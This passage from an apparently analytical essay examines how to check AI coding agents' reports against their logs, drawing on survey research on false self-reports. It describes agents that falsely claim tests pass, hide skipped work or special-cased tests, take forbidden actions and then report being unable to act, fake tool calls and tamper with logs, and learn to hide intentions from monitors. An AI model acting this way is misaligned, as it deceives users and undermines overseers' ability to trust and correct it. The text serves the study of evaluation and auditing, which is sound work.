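Separate conversations are the more realistic test for anyone who questions a model first and gives it work in a later conversation. In that setting, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation between their answers and their behaviour across the four tasks. Telling models to adopt a described character made their answers more consistent across conversations but did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine.

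### Generic and flattering self-descriptions

A model could describe itself accurately without knowing anything about itself. Most AI assistants behave alike in some ways, so a model could often be right just by describing a typical assistant. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using 12 models (three of them counted twice, with and without extra reasoning) and nine sets of behavioural tests.

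One set of tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict these rates, and checked whether it could identify the subjects where it gave way most often. They asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information about its own behavior in particular, it should do better on the questions about itself.

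| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Short description, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Short description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

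Models did no better when asked about themselves. If anything, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. This result also casts doubt on how much self-knowledge the AgentHabit scores reflect, because Song and colleagues compared the models' answers with random guessing, not with a description of a typical assistant.

Asking a model about itself did make its answers more flattering. In the six sets of tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given a short description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. When they were shown the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On a test of ability, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence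 than the tests they had planned. But it fits an earlier finding by Salecha and colleagues (2024), cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, that models show a human-like social-desirability bias when answering Big Five personality questionnaires.

A model could give flattering answers because it knows its own faults and conceals them, or because it doesn't know them accurately. Blandfort and Pawar tried a version of the item count technique, which survey researchers had used to let nonvoters answer in secret. It revealed nothing more where direct questions had failed, although the test was large enough to detect an effect. In one set of tests about dangerous behaviour, models flatly denied that they or any other named model would misbehave, but gave more varied and more accurate answers about AI agents in general. If they were concealing anything in those denials, it was apparently what they knew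 about AI assistants as a group.

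## Matching an agent's claims to its log

A researcher checking whether people voted has to find each person in a file of millions. Someone checking an AI agent's report can usually find the right log easily, because a session identifier links the two. The harder task is claim matching, which means deciding which of the session's actions, if any, supports each statement in the report. A session can contain dozens of actions, so the checker may match a claim to an unrelated action or overlook the one that supports it, just as a researcher may match a person to the wrong voter record or miss the right one.

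### Splitting and sorting a report

Suppose an agent ends a session with the message "I fixed the date bug in billing.py without touching the database settings, and all tests pass." A checker first splits this into separate claims, since some may be true and others false. In their study of the SWE-chat sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an AI model do this and sort the claims into three types.

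| Type of claim | Example | Share of claims | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I edited billing.py" | 63% | An edit to that file |
| Outcome | "All tests pass" | 32% | A later action that tested the result |
| Non-action | "I did not touch the database settings" | 5% | No change to those settings |

The program then uses simple rules to match as many claims as it can. If the agent claims to have done something and names a file or command, the program looks for the first log entry whose target contains that name. If the agent claims not to have done something to a file, the program accepts the claim if no log entry involves that file.

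These rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they are crude. Matching on the file name alone could confirm an agent's claim to have edited billing.py when it had only opened the file. The rules could also reject an agent's true statement that it hadn't changed the database settings, because it had read them.

The rules settled 45% of the claims. Most of the others went to an AI judge, which received the claim and actions from the session and decided whether any of those actions supported it.

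### A judge that was too generous

To test the judge, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of the claims it had decided, without looking at its verdicts.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge and the human agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement. The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the human 36%. If both had decided at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is (0.556 − 0.455)/(1 − 0.455), or 0.185, which is very poor.

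Most of the judge's errors also favored the agent. The judge accepted 37 claims that the human found unsupported, and rejected only seven that the human accepted. Over the whole collection, the matching had found 35% of claims unsupported. Because the judge was lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

The human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. In an earlier round of coding that allowed "partly supported" as an answer, 77% of the judgements used it. Many claims evidently have some basis in the log, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot show.

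Other judges make different mistakes, so a new judge may not err in the same direction as the last one. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a mechanical check of whether an agent's answer is based on its tool results with a judge that saw the log. The mechanical check passed 20.9% of the answers, and the judge only 6.4%. The two agreed 78% of the time, but both rejected most answers and so would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.09. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, a judge that saw the whole session was too lenient on 79 points and too strict on 69, while a judge that saw one step at a time was too lenient on 188.

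### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Doctors face a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. It needs the test's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people that it clears. The share who test positive is then

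apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, for example, 12 of 225 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate to 2.4%. When few people have a disease, a 3% false positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones.

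*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for AI judges. In the sample of 99 claims, a "case" is a claim that the human found supported:

- Sensitivity is 29/36, or 0.8056.
- Specificity is 26/63, or 0.4127.
- The apparent rate of support is 66/99, or 0.6667.

The corrected rate is (0.6667 + 0.4127 − 1)/(0.8056 + 0.4127 − 1), which is 0.0794/0.2183, or about 36%.

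This must equal the share the human found, 36 of 99, because the error rates came from the same claims. The correction is useful when a judge then assesses thousands of claims that no person has read, but this judge is too inaccurate for that. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often. Dividing by 0.2183 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than four. If the judge accepted 70% of a new batch of claims, the corrected rate would be 52%. If it accepted 60%, the corrected rate would be 6%. If it accepted less than about 59%, the corrected rate would be negative.

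Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the estimate. If the error rates were based on only 36 supported and 63 unsupported claims, an estimate of 36% would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points, however large the new batch. The 95% confidence interval would run from below zero to 78%.

A judge's error rates may also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. *J* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler shows that applying one set of error rates to both models can give high confidence in the wrong ranking of their accuracy. Anyone ranking agents by honesty should therefore check some claims from each agent by hand.

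The 99 claims are also not a random sample. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took some from each category of the judge's verdicts, so the 66 acceptances partly reflect how many they took from each. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much this can matter. A program searches the medical records of 1,100 patients and flags 100 as having a disease. Reviewers check 50 flagged patients, of whom 49 are ill, and 50 unflagged ones, of whom three are. Among the patients checked, the program flagged 49 of the 52 who were ill, a sensitivity of 94%. But three in 50 implies 60 missed cases among all 1,000 unflagged patients, against 98 found among the 100 flagged. The corrected sensitivity is 98/158, or 62%.

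Sampling by verdict distorts another measure less, the chance that a given verdict is right. The human found support for 29 of the 66 claims that the judge accepted (44%) and for seven of the 33 that it rejected (21%). If the judge had accepted 80% of all the claims it saw, a better estimate of true support would be 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 21%, or 39%. This assumes that the researchers sampled at random within each verdict, and leaves out the claims that the rules had settled. The 36% support rate in the sample therefore illustrates the method and does not estimate how many of coding agents' claims have support.

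### Giving the judge less to do

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with three human annotators on 200 cases. The AI judges agreed well with the annotators about whether an agent had read certain files, but struggled when they had to follow every action through a long log.

Smyth and colleagues avoid this difficulty in OverclaimBench by never showing the judge the log. An ordinary program compares the text of the files with what the agent's tools returned, and lists which files the agent opened. The judge receives only this list and the agent's report, and classifies the claims in the report.

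Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. In most of the other cases, the verdict depended on whether the agent had claimed to read everything or had only failed to mention the gap. This consistency doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, since it may misread the same phrase each time. But anyone who doubts a verdict can check it by comparing a short report with a list of files.

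This method checks only one kind of claim. It works because the researchers knew in advance to check coverage and had the text of every file. In an ordinary session, an agent may claim almost anything, and no one can give a program a list for every possible claim.

### Why "all tests pass" is hard to check

The claim "I edited billing.py" should match a log entry that contains the file's name and the change. To confirm "all tests pass", a checker has to establish that the agent ran every test, that they all passed, and that the agent didn't change the code afterwards.

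Changes made after the last check are easy to miss. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required reports in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's statement that its work is verified only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the code. Some results are ambiguous even under this rule. In two sessions on the same task, a program that looks for broken web links reported a failure. Because the task involved a deliberately broken link, the failure could have meant that the code worked, and the reviewer left both sessions undecided.

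A test command in the log doesn't guarantee that any test ran. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that was repairing pytest, a program for running tests, and deleted a line that pytest needed to start. None of the four checks ran, so the result was neither a pass nor a failure. That agent didn't claim success, but another agent, working on the web software Django, broke the start-up in a similar way and reported that it had fixed the fault.

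Tests can also pass while the fault remains. Programs often send their output in batches, and a "flush" command is meant to send any waiting output immediately. In one version of Django, this command did nothing. An AI model from the Qwen family tried to fix this by making the program flush after every piece of text, but left the command itself broken. The test wrote some text, gave the command, wrote more text, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at any point, so it passed. The change also caused an error for outputs that can't be flushed, which had worked before. The log would show that the test had passed, and a checker who stopped there would accept a false claim that the command now worked.

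Another approach is to run the work again. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that checks research papers written by AI agents by running their code and collecting evidence for each claim, until it has enough or reaches a spending limit. This can show that a result holds, but not that the agent did what it reported. For example, if an agent falsely says it ran the tests and they all passed, a rerun in which they pass won't reveal that it never ran them.

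### What the log leaves out

An honest claim can lack support because the log is incomplete. Coding tools differ in how they store subagents' work, so Smyth and colleagues had to add the subagents' records to each log. Without these records, a main agent that truthfully reported a review done by its subagents would have seemed to overclaim, just as a voter whose record is missing seems to have lied about voting.

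Other work leaves too little detail in the log to check the agent's claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports with statements such as "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests", where the log showed only a handful of edits and a command that saved the changes. A single command can run a script that changes dozens of files, so these numbers may be right even though the log can't confirm them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, under one set of guidance, logs should record the action an agent requested but need not record details such as the recipient. Such a log could show that an agent had sent an email, but not that the email went to the right person.

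Most logs also contain little of the agent's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions included any, and the reasoning entries were typically about 40 characters long, which suggests that they were summaries. So a log may show that an agent never ran the tests, but not whether it lost track or decided to skip them.

One remedy is to keep a second record that the agent can't alter. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes putting a software wrapper around each program the agent calls. The wrapper records every call in a folder the agent has no permission to change. A script then compares this record with the agent's own list of steps, looking for calls that appear in only one of the two and for details that differ. This would catch an error seen in real use, where an agent reported searching the region "Montreal" but had searched "Ashburn".

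Smyth and colleagues note that AI agents falsified parts of their own logs in a documented incident in 2026, which is another reason independent records matter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concludes that no operator can prove that a log is tamper-proof. Operators can make tampering detectable by signing the entries and leaving a copy of the latest signature with someone else. They can find missing entries by comparing the log with a record the agent doesn't write. Neither step reveals an event that is missing from both records.

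### Tools that link claims to evidence

Several groups are building software to do the matching for users. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns the agent's log into a diagram. The program first copies the messages, tool calls and results unchanged. An AI model then groups these into steps and draws labelled links between them, for example from a command to the file it produced, from a change to the test that checked it, and from evidence to the claim it supports. A user can start at a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

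In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, and its tests passed. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and tested again. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the diagram showed which test covered which part of the work.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions but did not measure how often its links are right. They warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and that the software that captures tool calls live may miss some, so LEDGER also keeps the full transcript and lets users open it.

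There is much better evidence for Sauron, a tool that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues tested on simulated personal-assistant tasks in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026). Sauron checks an agent's work against a list of written requirements. An AI investigator searches the log and the files the agent left behind, and must cite the exact location of each piece of evidence. A separate checker then looks up that location. It compares exact values mechanically and sends matters of interpretation to a model that sees only the investigator's statement and the cited passage. In one task, the agent had to save a report of the user's spending. The report put Amazon purchases at $1,147, but the account data in the log added up to $1,832.48, so the agent failed the requirement that the two match.

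People had already judged 2,586 such requirements, and Sauron's judgments differed from theirs on 65. In all but three of these cases, the difference was over how to read the requirement, not what the evidence showed. Sanayei and colleagues then planted faults, including fabricated claims, in 637 sessions and compared each with a clean version. They ran the same test on other AI judges, including Autorubric and Gandalf.

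| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms on clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric, without the log | 51% | 68% |

Youden's *J*, the share of faults caught minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.95 for Sauron and was 0.22 for the judge in the SWE-chat study. If Sauron's *J* were as high on real reports, the correction for its errors would be small and stable.

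That is uncertain, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones and someone had written out the requirements in advance, which nobody does for the sentences in an agent's report. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on TRAIL, a collection of logs in which people had marked real errors. Sauron had to classify each error as one of 21 types and locate it in the log. It did both correctly for 44% of the errors in general research tasks, but for only 10% in software repair. On the software repair logs, Gandalf did both for 6% of the errors and TRAIL's own judge for 4%.

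## Which lessons carry over to AI self-reports

After a checker has compared an AI agent's claims with its log, someone still has to explain the mismatches. Survey researchers have been explaining similar mismatches in human self-reports since the 1940s. One can argue either that their experience applies directly to AI agents or that it mostly misleads.

### The case for using the survey research

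A record check compares two accounts of the same event, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not a person wrote either one. The four cells, the error rates and the problem with one-directional designs therefore apply to AI agents' reports as they do to people's answers about voting.

AI researchers can make the same mistakes. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) began with a small model working on programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass. A label based only on the agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of success, but in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. Anyone who relied on that label would have wrongly counted nine lies, much as researchers who missed voters' records counted honest people as liars.

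On this view, AI researchers who ignore the older work will spend years rediscovering it.

### The case against

Psychologists developed ideas such as embarrassment and telescoping to explain people, and applying those terms to a model can make a guess about causes sound like a finding. A nonvoter who claims to have voted has a reputation or self-image to protect, but a model has no reputation in the human sense. A voter also has to remember the election, while an agent often writes its report with the record of its tool calls still in the text it is working from.

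Unlike with a human respondent, researchers can also run a model hundreds of times from the same starting point, and its developer can retrain it on the results. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training. Even without retraining, a model's account of itself can shift with the examples in its prompt. Konrad's *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* found this for reports of emotion-like states.

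The first view is right about measurement. The second is right that an explanation supported by evidence from voters needs new evidence, some of which now exists, before anyone applies it to AI agents.

### Forgetting with the log in view

Forgetting explains little of what OverclaimBench found. The files fit within each model's context, the text it can take in at once. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent might lose track of a few of the 240 files, but it is unlikely to lose track of nine tenths of them.

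In October 2026, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram tested this more directly in *The Agent Knew*. Their agents used simulated tools for jobs such as exporting data or granting access, and one fact, such as a line in a policy, made a particular action forbidden. Some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When refused, they told the user they had been unable to go ahead.

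The researchers then inserted the true activity log just before the agent wrote its report. False reports fell only from 80% to 71%, whereas most should have disappeared if the agents had only lost the information. A reminder to re-check increased false reports.

Missing information therefore explains few of these false reports. This doesn't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone, since an agent may have given more weight to the refusal than to the log. The 71% also doesn't represent agents' reports in general, because it comes from episodes in which the agent asked for permission too late. Across 1,081 forbidden actions by three agents, 70% of the reports were false after such a request and 8% were false otherwise. Two of the three agents rarely made such requests.

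Agents do sometimes correct a false report when they see evidence against it. In 5 of 40 runs in a later part of Ghosh's study, the agent used its first command to write both the program and a report that the tests had passed, before running any tests. The tests then failed, and all five agents rewrote the report truthfully. Some false claims may therefore start as predictions that the agent never corrects.

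Memory matters more in long sessions. When a session outgrows the context, the surrounding software may replace the earlier part with a summary, and the agent then has to report from it. Subagents cause a similar problem because the main agent may see only what they tell it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A survey has the same weakness when one person answers for a whole household.

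### Training that rewards reports of success

A model could give flattering reports about its work without wanting to look good. Developers train models partly by having people or other models grade the models' work and reinforcing whatever scores well. A grader who sees only the final message can't tell whether the model completed a review or just made a convincing claim that it did, so training can reinforce false claims.

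Suppose a grader gives 9 points to a report that claims a complete review and 6 to one that admits a gap (the numbers are invented). An agent that has skipped some files scores three points more by hiding the gap. If the grader checks the log with probability *q* and gives a false claim no points, a false claim scores 9(1 − *q*) on average. Admitting the gap then scores higher only when *q* is above one third.

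Some evidence suggests that training has worked this way. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which human raters rated assertive answers as more factual than they were, and training on human ratings made models more persuasive but not correspondingly more accurate.

Models also tend to describe their habits too favorably, as expected. In 96.4% of their answers to the AgentHabit questionnaire, models said they admit their mistakes, but they did so in only 22.9% of the observed cases. Song and colleagues do not consider a desirability bias established, and the models might instead be describing what a good assistant ought to do.

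None of this proves that training caused the false claims in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues say they didn't test the idea, and they offer another explanation. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always finished them, the models would always have both done the work and reported it done. Training would then have rewarded no false claims, but it would also have given the models no reason to prefer finishing a task to saying it was finished. The remedy in that case would be harder training tasks, whereas under the first explanation it would be graders who look at the log. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and let the grader see the log for only one of them.

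Whatever the cause, researchers can look for signs that an agent had the facts, which survey researchers could rarely do. Some models write out reasoning before they act. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions. Five of the models cheated, in 467 runs altogether, by editing the test or by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Two AI judges compared their reasoning with their reports:

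| | Share of the 467 runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning recognised the conflict | 97% |
| Reasoning considered whether someone would notice | 35% |
| Report explained the conflict clearly | 30% |
| Reasoning recognised the conflict, but the report hid or misdescribed it | 34% |

This is much closer to evidence of knowing misreporting than anything in a voter file. But written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drives a model's answer, and two of the models supplied only summaries of their reasoning. The reports were also often true but incomplete. An agent that special-cased a bad test and wrote "all tests pass" had misled its user without saying anything false.

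Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. Both had the same tasks and instructions, so evidently not all AI agents hide their shortcuts under pressure.

### Errors in one direction

The best argument that people lie about voting starts from the fact that their errors mostly go in one direction. OverclaimBench can't yet support the same argument about AI agents, because it does not score underclaiming by the agents that opened every file.

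If four of those 366 agents had wrongly said that they left files unopened, the agents' errors would be about as lopsided as those of voters. If 190 had wrongly said so, agents would be equally unreliable in both directions, and training for apparent success would be a poor explanation of their errors. The small *AgentSWE* test suggests that the errors are lopsided, but the records contradicted only nine of its reports.

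Even if the errors were mostly in one direction, they could have an innocent explanation. An agent that ended every report with "I reviewed all the files", whatever it had done, would sometimes overstate its work but never understate it. Stock phrases can't explain every report, since 152 agents admitted a gap, but some models may rely on them more than others.

Another reason to run checks in both directions is that a one-way check can teach a model to say less. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models' reports of which parts of a question influenced their answers. A checker can test such a report by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. Since this costs money, it seems sensible to check mainly the parts the model says were important.

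That rule penalises honest models. Suppose changing a fact alters the answer half the time, and the model truthfully reports its influence as 0.5. The checker runs three trials, so the measured share can't be exactly one half. If the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the result, it averages 0.5 × 0.5/3, or 0.083. A model that reports zero influence for everything is never checked, so it gets no penalty. If the checker picked facts at random instead, reporting zero for this fact would bring an average penalty of 0.5² + 0.083, or 0.333, per check.

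Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would do. When the agent's reports determined which factors were checked, it reported zero for 37% of them. When 10% of the checks were assigned without regard to the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. The share of such checks needed depends on the case. It would be 25% if every factor were as uncertain as the one above, but only 4% if each altered the answer nine times in ten. Rewarding the agent for each factor it reported led it to claim influences that didn't exist. Survey designers made a similar mistake when they judged health questionnaires by how many doctor visits people reported.

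Five real models usually chose the report with the highest reward when they could see a table of rewards, but chose it much less often when they had only a description of the rule. The danger is therefore probably greatest during training, which can reinforce highly rewarded reports without the model having to work out which ones they are.

### Warning an agent, and asking it

Warnings can change what agents do. Ghosh repeatedly gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 programming tasks, each with one impossible test, and added a different sentence to its instructions each time.

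| Added sentence | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the whole session | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the others may have worked partly by reminding the model of a rule. Ghosh also offered the model a supposedly unrecorded tool. The model cheated on only four of the 60 tasks and never with that tool, though a person who feared only detection would surely have been tempted to use it.

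Other models respond differently. In Ozer and Nti's study, when a notice said that a human auditor would review every change, Kimi K3 cheated in 43% of runs instead of 95%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 75% instead of 97%. The notice made little or no difference to DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemini, and the planned test across the five original models did not find a statistically significant effect.

Survey researchers warn people about voter files after the election, when the warning can change only their answers. Ghosh warned agents before they started work, as did Ozer and Nti, so the warnings could also change what the agents did. Less cheating is welcome, but it doesn't show that warnings make agents report more honestly.

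*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) comes closer to testing reports. The researchers put agents in teams of three with a scripted teammate, which in some teams admitted in the team chat that it had cheated. They told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Agents mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final reports about as often when they had been told this (31%) as when they hadn't (29%). But the notice was about the chat, not the final reports, and the agents were reporting a teammate's cheating rather than their own.

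Asking for a report may do more. After each of 55 runs in which a Claude model had cheated, Ghosh asked the model for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the shortcut. Before being asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 runs, mostly because they had written nothing to the user.

The question invited disclosure and came after the tests had accepted the work, when an honest answer could no longer make the agent fail. Ozer and Nti's agents wrote their reports as they submitted their work, and only 30% of those that cheated explained it clearly. Timing and the choice of models may each explain some of the difference.

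### Training on the check itself

A survey respondent will probably hear a warning only once, whereas a developer can build a check into training and apply it millions of times. This could make a model more honest if the check catches every kind of false report. If it catches only some kinds, the model may learn to avoid only those, or to get around the check.

Ghosh cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models trained too hard against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Agents may also interfere with the record. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the incident, some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs and tested ways to tamper with them. According to Smyth and colleagues, at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool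 calls.

Honesty rewarded on one kind of task may also fail to carry over to another. OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but on OverclaimBench its later GPT-5.6 models seldom admitted gaps. This may be an example, though nobody has the before-and-after comparison needed to show it.

A newer method trains models to confess. After finishing a task, the model answers a separate question about whether it broke any rules. A judge rewards the confession only for accuracy, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the task. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI found that models trained this way confessed somewhat more often on unfamiliar tests.

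That result needs a comparison with simply asking the model. Without the training, the model already confessed fairly well when asked, and a review of its failures found no deliberate omissions before or after training. The improvement may have come from longer and more thorough answers. Where asking alone reveals every shortcut, as it did in Ghosh's study, confession training can't reveal any more. A convincing test would use a situation where the untrained model answers the same question falsely.

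Joglekar and colleagues came closer to this in another experiment. A model learned to trick a weak grader into thinking each line of its answer had the right number of words, but it still learned to confess almost every time the count was wrong. They didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so they can't say how often the model would have confessed anyway.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that lied, some because researchers had trained them to. Training on honest self-reports raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests. Reserving a special part of the output for honest statements worked no better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to be honest.

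Researchers also have to check whether models confess to faults they don't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes models with deliberately planted faults and a control model with none. The control still gave a specific and sinister-sounding confession, and its details depended largely on the question. A developer who counted only how often faulty models confess would give a perfect score to a model that confesses to everything.

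### Thousands of runs are not thousands of respondents

Survey researchers interview thousands of people because each one adds information about the public. Running one model a thousand times adds information mainly about that model, so it does little to make conclusions about other models more certain.

Treating the 774 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench as independent respondents gives a false-claim rate of 52.8%, with a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. But the 12 models' rates range from 10% to 74%. Averaging those rates and basing the margin on how much they differ gives 55%, plus or minus 11 points. Even that margin is optimistic, because several models come from the same developers. Song and colleagues scored how similarly pairs of models behave, with 1 meaning identical. The three GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93, compared with 0.80 for all pairs, though the Claude models averaged only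 0.77.

Agents that work together can also influence one another. In the team experiment, 66% of agents cheated when the scripted teammate said it had cheated, compared with 56% when the teammate said it had reported the problem honestly.

Someone deciding whether to use a particular model has the advantage of being able to run it on the same task 100 times, which nobody can do with a voter and an election. But the tasks must vary too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs of Ozer and Nti's tasks, yet it cheated on 39 of Ghosh's 90 tasks that had a single wrong test. The instructions also differed. A researcher with only one of these sets of tasks could have run it thousands of times and still formed the wrong impression of the model.

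### An audit that could separate the explanations

The results and gaps of these studies suggest a design that would distinguish these explanations better than any study has so far, but nobody has shown that it works.

The audit would use models from several developers and many different tasks, including some that agents usually finish and some that they usually don't. When an agent stops work, the researchers would save the session, copy it, and give each copy a different request for a report. Because the work is identical in every copy, consistent differences between the reports must come from the request. Fayyazi and colleagues already restart agents from a saved point in this way.

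Some copies would get a neutral question, such as "Which files did you open, and which did you not?" Others would get one that invites a flattering answer, such as "Can you confirm that the review is complete?" The researchers would also tell half of each group that someone will compare the report with the log. Since this warning comes after the work, it could change only the report. In some of the long sessions, the researchers would show the agent the full log again.

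Each copy of a model should get only one request. Ozer and Nti gave models a standard questionnaire on patience and found that adding a sentence about being under pressure raised measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the models had already answered the questionnaire in the same conversation. The models apparently treated the repeated question as a cue to answer differently.

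Checkers would then look in the log for each claim in the report, and in the report for each important action in the log. They would include sessions in which the agent had finished everything, and choose some checks at random. Because an AI judge's errors can differ between models, people would code a random sample of reports from every model and every version of the request, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The analysis would treat models and tasks, not individual runs, as the units that vary.

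| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Putting the log back removes most false claims | The agent had lost the information |
| Finished agents deny their work as often as unfinished ones overclaim | Ordinary confusion, with no lean toward success |
| The neutral question removes most false claims without a warning | A stock phrase or a leading question |
| The warning reduces false claims even with the neutral question and the log in view | The agent had the facts, and what it reported depended on who might check |
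| False claims persist in every version | A trained habit of reporting success, or an error in the log or the judge |

The hand-coded sample would help with the last row by showing whether the judge was at fault. Showing that training had created the habit would still require the experiment with two graders. Developers would also have to keep the audit's tasks and questions out of training, or a good result might show only that the model had learned to pass the audit.
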